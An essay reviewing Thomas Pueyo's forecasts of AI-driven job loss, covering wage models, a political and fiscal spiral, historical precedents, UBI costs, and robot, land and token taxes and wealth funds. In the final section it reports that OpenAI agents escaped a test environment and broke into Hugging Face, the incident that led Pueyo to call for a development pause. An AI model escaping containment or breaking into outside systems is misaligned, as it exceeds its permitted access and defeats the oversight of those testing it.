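The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* objects that computing capacity is growing by orders of magnitude, unlike the industrial capacity of a trading partner. Smith answers that a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to ordinary work means giving up more and more value, and human pay can rise accordingly. But in Restrepo's basic model, once AI can do all the essential work, each extra unit of computing adds the same amount of output, so its value levels off and so do wages. Wages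 could grow again in his extended model, where AI also does scientific research, because better technology raises the output of people and machines alike, though the labour share would still fall towards zero.

Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much people are paid for the work it gives them. Smith's doctor can't charge more than the $200 of value she produces, and the principle would still hold if that value were $2. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His estimate covers only wages, and people could still live on dividends or welfare.

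His argument starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land:

Output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

A is technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AGI multiplies the supply of labour, and machines can build more capital, but land stays fixed. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n*, the wage is multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. With an invented value of 0.1 for *c*, a thousandfold expansion halves wages, and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter of their original level.

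Better technology can make up the loss, and in the first case doubling productivity would be enough. Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years after AGI. But he expects innovation to approach physical limits eventually, while AI keeps bidding for land and energy. When human wages fell to subsistence in the past, hunger reduced the number of workers and stopped the fall. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so hunger wouldn't reduce their number, and wages could fall below what humans need to survive.

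The three differ in whether they assume that people and AI will compete for something essential that nobody can make more of. Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and he concedes that his guarantee fails if people in his AI-free zone must bid for land or energy. Smith's optimism depends on something limiting AI's use of those resources, while Barnett assumes there is no such limit.

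In Pueyo's utopia, energy and materials are nearly free and land is plentiful, so Barnett's problem doesn't arise. But he expects land, energy and raw materials to be the last things to become abundant, because moving physical things is harder than moving data. Wages would therefore be most at risk during the transition, which is the period he worries about.

None of the three arguments leads to Alice's 20% unemployment, because in all of them wages adjust until everyone who accepts the going rate has work. Mass unemployment requires something more, such as minimum wages, slow retraining or jobs that pay too little to be worth taking. Pueyo relies mostly on slow retraining.

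### The spiral

From job losses Pueyo derives a political crisis that feeds on itself:

1. Job losses hollow out the middle class, while a few people become very rich.
2. Voters turn against the economic system and elect socialists, who raise taxes on those still earning.
3. The automators leave. This is Pueyo's word for the founders, executives, developers and designers who automate the rest of the economy and can live anywhere. He expects them to choose places such as Texas, Puerto Rico, Dubai or Singapore.
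4. Tax revenue falls, but governments don't want to cut benefits when inequality is rising, so they borrow or print money.
5. Inflation rises, debt costs more to service, currencies lose value and some governments default.
6. Businesses invest less or close, which destroys more jobs and shrinks the tax base again.

His example of the second step is Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist whom New Yorkers elected mayor in November 2025. Pueyo thinks Mamdani's programme sounds nice but will backfire. In The OSVerse's *Explaining the World Through Geography, History and Data*, a podcast interview released in January 2026, he describes the victory as part of a trend. He says graduates with $100,000 or $200,000 of debt expected to join the elite but can't find jobs. He calls this the overproduction of elites, a term from the historian Peter Turchin. He says a short-term move towards socialism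 is probably his biggest fear.

Mamdani campaigned mostly on the cost of living, promising a rent freeze, free buses and free childcare, so his win is weak evidence about AI. Anger over automation also hasn't reliably helped the left. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that American districts more exposed to robots swung towards Donald Trump in 2016. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2021 that exposure to robots increased support for the radical right in western Europe. Those voters were often industrial workers, and indebted graduates may choose differently. But a nationalist government could respond with tariffs or limits on immigration instead of the tax rises that drive the automators out in the spiral.

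Cowen expects political upheaval even without mass unemployment. He thinks that roughly two-thirds of the well-paid professionals who rose by following the rules could lose their position over 20 to 25 years. They would still earn a good living, but they are the people who fund and run political parties.

### The Luddites and 1848

Pueyo argues that earlier waves of automation, which economists often cite to answer fears of automation, ended well mostly for the workers' descendants. He says the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were right to oppose automation because they lost livelihoods that never came back. In the podcast he adds that agriculture took about 125 years to shrink from 70% of workers to 2%, which left time for new industries to grow. He expects AI to leave only years for that adjustment.

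His view of the Luddites is well supported. CPA Canada's *Rage against the machine*, a review of a history of the movement, reports that wages in the wool trade fell by almost half over two decades. Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* says that average real wages in Britain stagnated between 1770 and 1840 while output per worker grew by 46%. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, calls this history contested at best in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025). But the dispute is mainly about average wages, and a rising average would not have helped a weaver whose trade had collapsed.

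Anger can also come before the job losses. 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine* recounts that weavers turned against the power loom when few were in use, because they could see what it would do to them. A backlash against AI could likewise start while employment figures still look healthy.

Pueyo's second precedent is weaker. He argues that the Industrial Revolution created so many losers that they revolted across Europe in 1848 and embraced a new political system, communism. He grants that the economic trigger was different, but still sees poor people rising up against an unfair system during a major economic shift.

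Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer tested explanations for the revolts in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848* (2001), using data on 27 European countries. They concluded that the main trigger was immediate economic misery, or the fear of it, after the bad harvests of 1845 to 1847 and the industrial slump that followed. Britain, which had the most machines, had no revolution. Many of the rebels elsewhere wanted constitutions, national independence or an end to feudal dues. Marx and Engels wrote the *Communist Manifesto* before the fighting in Paris began, and it had little influence on events that year. 1848 can serve as a warning because a sudden fall in living standards can topple governments, whatever causes it.

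### Would the automators leave?

In *More Pathfinding With Thomas Pueyo*, an interview with Sotonye (2024) first published in Neo Narrative, Pueyo was already predicting that taxpayers would leave their countries. He expected AI to create billionaires who run companies alone and can live anywhere. He thought tax bases would probably "crumble" as countries competed for these people, and he wondered whether someone would build new city-states to cater to them.

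He explains the pressure with some arithmetic in the podcast. About 45% of Americans of all ages work. If half of them lost their jobs, he reckons that about two people in ten would still be working, and each would have to pay $4,000 to give each of the other eight $1,000. By the same reasoning, each worker would pay about $1,700 at Alice's 20% unemployment, compared with about $1,200 at today's employment rate. Her world would need higher taxes, but not yet the ruinous ones that he thinks would drive people out.

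He offers no data on how many rich people would leave, and studies of past tax rises suggest that most stay. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Cristobal Young and colleagues used tax records for every American who earned at least $1 million in a year. About 2.4% of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of all taxpayers. Many had families and businesses that tied them to a place.

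Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found a larger effect in California, which raised its top income tax rates by up to three percentage points in 2012. An extra 0.8% of top-bracket taxpayers left the following year. Within a year, the state also lost almost half of the extra revenue it had expected, mostly because people who stayed reported less income. Governments could therefore run short of money, as Pueyo predicts, without many people leaving.

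Inventors resemble his automators more closely. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, studied the top 1% of inventors by patent quality. When these inventors could keep 1% more of each extra dollar they earned in a country, the number of foreign ones there rose by about 1%, but the number of native ones by only 0.03%. High taxes may therefore do more to keep founders from moving to a country than to make those already there leave.

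Recent evidence is mixed. Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1% in 2022, and the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv counted more than 30 very rich people who left that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Massachusetts introduced an extra 4% tax on income above $1 million in 2023 and collected more than twice the $1 billion it had budgeted for the first full fiscal year.

These figures may understate the danger in Pueyo's scenario, because each departure matters more when a few people hold most of the wealth. Krugman, in *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman*, discusses an estimate that the 20 richest Americans already own wealth equal to 12–13% of a year's US GDP. Someone who runs a company alone with AI also has no staff or offices to keep them in one place.

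The later steps of the spiral depend on the country. Euro-area governments can't print money on their own, so they would face spending cuts or default before inflation. Pueyo told Sotonye that AI would make supply grow faster than demand and push prices down. Printing money would cause general inflation only if governments did it faster than AI made goods cheaper, although housing and other things that stay scarce could still get more expensive.

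### Why the US and China would be hit last

Pueyo expects the spiral to reach Europe, Canada and Australia first. He considers the United States less exposed because it controls most of the value that AI creates and can tax it. Its size and isolation also make people reluctant to leave, its states compete to keep taxes low, and its political culture is hostile to socialism. He considers China less exposed too, because it has a decent AI industry and a strong government that already redistributes wealth and restricts the movement of people and capital. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* similarly argues that rapid AI progress would endanger every country without its own frontier AI, because they would have little economic or political leverage.

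The United States also has the advantage of taxing its citizens wherever they live, which Pueyo mentions only when he discusses Europe. An automator who moves from New York to Texas escapes state and city income tax but still owes federal tax, and one who moves to Dubai generally has to give up citizenship to escape that too. Most other rich countries stop taxing people's foreign income once they move away for good. That makes Europe more exposed to such departures than New York, even though Pueyo sets both Alice's story and his example of socialist voting in New York.

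## What he says people and governments should do

### Advice for individuals

In March 2023 Pueyo said that people whose work is mostly intellectual and unregulated could either start using AI tools, become far more productive and perhaps found companies, or "wait for the AI to take your job". A year later he added that workers should be good at several things rather than rely on one deep specialism.

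The second idea is skill stacking, which means combining several skills. Pueyo described it before the AI boom in *How to Become the Best in the World at Something*, an essay he first published just before the pandemic. Hardly anyone can be the best at a single skill, but many people can reach the top 10% in several. In a city of a million, 100,000 people are in the top 10% for any one skill, 10,000 for two and only one person for six.

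Pueyo points out that this calculation assumes the skills are independent. If each further skill ruled out only half of the remaining people, about 3,000 people in the city would have all six. He therefore recommends skills that complement each other but are rarely found in the same person, such as engineering and public speaking.

A rare combination of skills is worth money only if somebody needs it. AI may also make the combination less rare, since an engineer who writes badly can now have a model draft a speech. Still, the advice fits Imas's argument that people whose jobs include many different tasks gain when AI takes over some of them, at least until it can do the rest.

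Pueyo doubts that most people can escape this way. He expects that most people who try to become influencers won't make a living from it. He thinks many people who retrain as nurses or electricians will also fail, because changing industries was hard even before AI agents competed for the work. He expects "brutal" competition among people who start AI companies and thinks most of them won't succeed. Even in ordinary times, about half of new American businesses with employees close within five years.

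Pueyo still wants people to try starting companies, because everyone else benefits. In his example, a company builds an AI lawyer and its founders become billionaires. A lawyer who lost her job sees that the product is weak in her field, so she and some partners build a better one. Other lawyers copy her and prices fall. Clients gain whichever company wins, but founders who fail bear the cost. His advice is therefore better for the economy as a whole than for an individual household, especially one like Alice's that can't pay the rent.

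### Working back from abundance

Pueyo's advice to governments comes from a thought experiment that starts just before full abundance and moves back towards the present. At that starting point, machines do all the work, but land, energy and raw materials are still limited. He thinks prices should determine whether the next ton of iron goes into computers, power stations or new coastline, because they show what people want most. If many people bid for beach houses, the price rises and machines build more coast.

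Today people get the money to buy things by working or investing, so what they can consume depends roughly on what they contribute. That link breaks once machines do everything better than people. Pueyo would replace this system with a universal basic income (UBI), an equal regular payment to everyone with no work condition. In his illustration, each person gets $10,000 a month, a household robot costs $1,000 and a flat in central Manhattan costs $100 million, so people can afford nearly anything except the few things that are still scarce. Disabled people would get a supplement.

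He then considers an earlier stage, when machines have taken 90% of jobs. Nurses, electricians and other local service workers still have work, and so do the people who automate jobs, a few of whom become extremely rich.

The UBI now has to be high enough to live on but low enough that people still train as nurses. Pueyo sets it at $1,000 a month and assumes these prices:

| Item | Assumed price |
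|---|---|
| Full lunch | $1 |
| Ride across town | $0.01 |
| Flat in a low-cost area | $200 a month |
| Electricity, phone and internet | $30 a month |
| Android | $3,000 |

Three such meals a day, the flat and the bills would cost about $320 a month, leaving $680 of the $1,000, enough to pay for an android in under five months. At today's prices, though, $1,000 a month is below the US poverty line for a single person. The plan works only if prices fall about as fast as jobs disappear, and Pueyo concedes in a footnote that housing might take too long to get cheaper.

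Pueyo thinks that with a UBI of $1,000 a month, people would still become electricians for $3,000 to $10,000 a month. If the UBI were $10,000 and nurses earned $3,000, he expects there would be a shortage of nurses until their pay rose. His comparison overstates the problem, because nurses would receive the UBI too. A nurse would have $13,000 a month, and someone without a job would have $10,000. With the $1,000 UBI, the nurse would have $4,000 and the other person $1,000, which is a much stronger reason to work, though taxes would narrow the gap.

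Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied a payment of exactly this size in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). The 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked only one or two hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. But they knew the money would stop, and a permanent income might lead more people to give up work.

### Who would pay

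Pueyo doubts that governments could fund this. About 45% of people in Western countries work today, and he imagines 10% supporting the other 90%. He says this would make the system eight times less viable, because there would be roughly twice as many non-workers and a quarter as many workers. Without rounding, the ratio of non-workers to workers would be about 7.4 times today's. But if machines took 90% of jobs, only 4.5% of people would still work, not 10%, and the ratio would be 17 times today's.

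| | Working | Not working | Non-workers per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 45% | 55% | 1.2 |
| Pueyo's figures | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| After losing 90% of today's jobs | 4.5% | 95.5% | 21 |

Neither version measures what a country can afford, because both ignore how much each worker produces. If output per worker rose tenfold as machines took 90% of the jobs, the economy would be as large as before. A UBI of $12,000 a year for 340 million US residents would cost about $4.1 trillion, or roughly one-seventh of the 2025 US economy. Existing taxes already take about a quarter, so this would be a large addition, but the economy could produce enough to pay it. It is less clear whether a government could collect the money once most income goes to automators and shareholders.

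For his second calculation, about those shareholders, Pueyo asked the chatbot Grok for the combined 2025 free cash flow of Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Broadcom, meaning the cash left after running costs and investment. The answer was $450 billion, or $110 per US resident per month, about a ninth of his UBI. He concludes this is not enough to live on.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares 2025 profits with the needs of a much more automated world. At Pueyo's future prices, $110 would buy a month's food, but not the flat. The companies' profits would also change enormously if their machines did 90% of all jobs. Profits might soar, or customers might get most of the gain through competition, as Pueyo hopes, which would leave little profit to tax.

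The economist Jesse Rothstein, a former chief economist at the US Department of Labor, also thinks the owners of the machines would have to fund a universal basic income. His 2019 study estimated that even a small income for the whole country would cost nearly twice as much as Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid combined. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* quotes him saying that the only way to pay for it is to "massively tax" the owners. Pueyo expects them to leave first, though the evidence on past tax rises suggests that most would stay.

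Governments could also try to attract remote workers. In 2024 Pueyo praised Tulsa, Oklahoma, which paid remote workers $10,000 each to move there. Of those who had completed a year, 76% had stayed. But other American cities lost most of what Tulsa gained, so a national government would benefit only by drawing people from abroad.

### Robot taxes

Pueyo calls taxing robots "stupid" because he thinks nobody can define a robot well enough to tax it. A humanoid machine may work at half a person's speed, a large machine may do the work of ten people, and a program may just make existing staff more productive. He also objects that the tax would make automation more expensive, and he wants as much automation as possible, as fast as possible, to lower prices.

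Some economists still see a case for a small robot tax. Suppose a robot costs $100 a day and replaces labour that costs $101. A 3% tax stops the firm from buying it, and society loses only $1 a day in savings. A robot that replaces $150 of labour is still worth buying. A small tax therefore deters only the least useful automation, while slowing the fall in wages for workers whom robots replace. The government then has less inequality to correct through income tax, which discourages work.

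Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), estimated that the best tax on robots in the United States would be between 1% and 3.7%. They also showed that the best rate can fall as automation advances. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a similar result in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, today's routine workers are too old to change occupation, and a government should tax robots only until those workers retire.

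These models support Pueyo's view of the long run, but not of the transition. They don't solve his problem of definition, though a government could avoid it by taxing all equipment and software more heavily. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Firms may therefore buy machines to save tax, even when the machines are no better than the workers they replace.

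Another option is to tax the use of AI. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and compares it to the taxes many countries levy on streaming services. A token tax would suit countries that use a lot of AI but produce little of it, because the supplier can't escape the tax by moving. Pueyo predicts that governments will have to tax the consumption of automation more than its production, but such a tax would raise prices, as a robot tax would.

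### Land

Pueyo expects governments to tax land much more heavily because it can't be moved to a low-tax place like Dubai. He thinks the cleverest way to do this is a Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners declare what their property is worth and pay a yearly tax on that value, but must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) proposed a version for land, companies and radio spectrum.

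Pueyo expects people to use land better if owners pay tax on a value they declare themselves and must sell to anyone who offers that price. A developer who could make much better use of a plot could then buy it at the declared price, and the owner couldn't hold out for more. If a plot is worth $400,000 to its owner and the tax is 2.5%, she pays $10,000 a year when she declares the true value. Declaring $200,000 would save her $5,000 a year, but anyone could then buy the plot for half of what it is worth to her. Declaring $600,000 would keep most buyers away but cost her an extra $5,000 a year.

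The tax can discourage investment. If the owner spends $100,000 on an extension and adds that to her declared value, she owes another $2,500 a year, so she may decide not to build. Posner and Weyl accept that the rate has to balance better use of property against this loss of investment. People may also hate that a richer stranger can force them out of their home. An ordinary land tax, based on an official valuation that ignores buildings, avoids both problems but does less to move land to the people who would use it best.

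Neither would pay for the whole UBI. William Larson of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that American land was worth about $23 trillion in 2009. Even at twice that value, a 2.5% tax would raise only about $280 per resident per month, before allowing for the fall in land prices that the tax would cause.

### Wealth funds

Pueyo also considers a public wealth fund, which would invest tax revenue in AI companies now and use the dividends to pay for a UBI later. Alternatively, the state could give every newborn some shares in the whole stock market. A fund would address one of his worries, because a European country without large AI companies could own part of the American ones, as Norway's fund already does. But he thinks governments lack the vision and discipline, and he wrote in November 2025 that he didn't foresee any party pushing for such a fund yet.

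Republicans in Congress had already passed a small version of the newborn scheme in July 2025. It gives each American child born between 2025 and 2028 an account with $1,000 from the government to invest in US shares. At a 5% annual return after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by the time the child is 18, which is less than three months of Pueyo's UBI.

In June 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders made a far larger proposal, a one-time tax that would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to give half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The fund could pay out 5% of the stock's average value each year but could never sell the stock. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and send every American $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026).

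The fund would pay $83 a month, a twelfth of Pueyo's UBI and close to the $110 he calculated from cash flow. To pay $1,000 a month at the same 5%, it would need about $82 trillion. The fund's advantage is that the public's stake would grow with the companies. But the money has to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't make a profit yet.

The bill would also give the public voting shares, and Sanders says board members could oppose decisions that would cause widespread job losses. That conflicts with Pueyo's wish to automate quickly, as does part of OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposals combine a public wealth fund with taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week.

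Roll Call considers the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump has said that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public, and senior officials have reportedly discussed government stakes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. Pueyo seems to have been wrong to doubt that politicians would take up the idea, but his doubt that they would manage such a fund well remains untested.

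### Pensions, universities and housing

Pueyo thinks countries are already moving towards a UBI under other names, a view he takes from Tyler Cowen. By Pueyo's account, Cowen stopped expecting a UBI in 2009, when Americans objected to helping neighbours who had taken on bad mortgages. Cowen instead expects governments to expand pensions, disability benefits, tax credits, free healthcare and free education. Pueyo disagrees that voters would reject a UBI, because he thinks equal payments to everyone are simple and seem fair.

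Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* offers some support for Cowen's prediction, since nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little. But it warns that democracy may depend on ordinary people's ability to strike. People living on a UBI have no labour to withdraw if a government cuts their payments.

Pueyo wants governments to simplify existing benefits and make them fairer. He would lower pensions, which he calls "ridiculously generous" in Spain and France, and raise the retirement age, with disability payments for people who can't work. Students would pay for university themselves, because he thinks much of higher education only signals ability to employers, though he is more open to public funding for science and engineering. He also wants governments to work hard to make housing, healthcare and education cheaper,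 since he expects that people who can afford everything except a home will still be angry.

Some of these proposals conflict with his forecasts. A later retirement age saves money while there are jobs for 66-year-olds, but once most jobs are gone, it only moves people from a pension to unemployment. Charging students is riskier because, unless far fewer people went to university, it would create more of the indebted, jobless graduates whose votes he fears.

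He promised more specific measures in *If I Were King, How Would I Prepare for AI?* (2025), a post for paying subscribers. In the free opening, he imagines being the monarch of a medium-sized developed country so that he can set politics aside, but the opening ends before he proposes anything.

### Should automation go faster?

One reader of the November 2025 essay, a former machine learning engineer, objected to the phrase "as much automation, as fast as possible". In his forecast, Pueyo assumes that a superintelligence doesn't "kill us all", and the reader argued that faster development makes it more likely that one will. Nobody yet knows how to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously, so the benefits of cheaper goods have to be weighed against that risk.

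In March 2024, Pueyo wrote that any chance above 5% of AI destroying the world should mean "Stop everything and focus only on this problem." He wrote *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In it, he called on the US government to arrange a pause in AI development with American and Chinese companies, so that researchers could use existing models to learn how to control new ones. He was less worried than before about AI improving itself within hours, and thought the chance of disaster had probably shrunk because people were finally reacting.

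Existing models could still automate work rapidly if developers paused work on stronger ones. But revenue from automation helps pay for the next models, so development and automation are hard to separate completely. A tax on automation would reduce that revenue, which gives anyone who wants development to slow down a reason to support it.

Slower automation would also help with job losses. If working lives last about 40 years and ages are evenly spread, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year. An occupation can shrink by half over 30 years through retirement alone, but if it shrinks that much in five years, employers have to dismiss most of the people whose jobs disappear. Young people would still find fewer openings if automation were slower, as they already have in jobs exposed to AI since 2022, but they could choose another career before training for a shrinking one.
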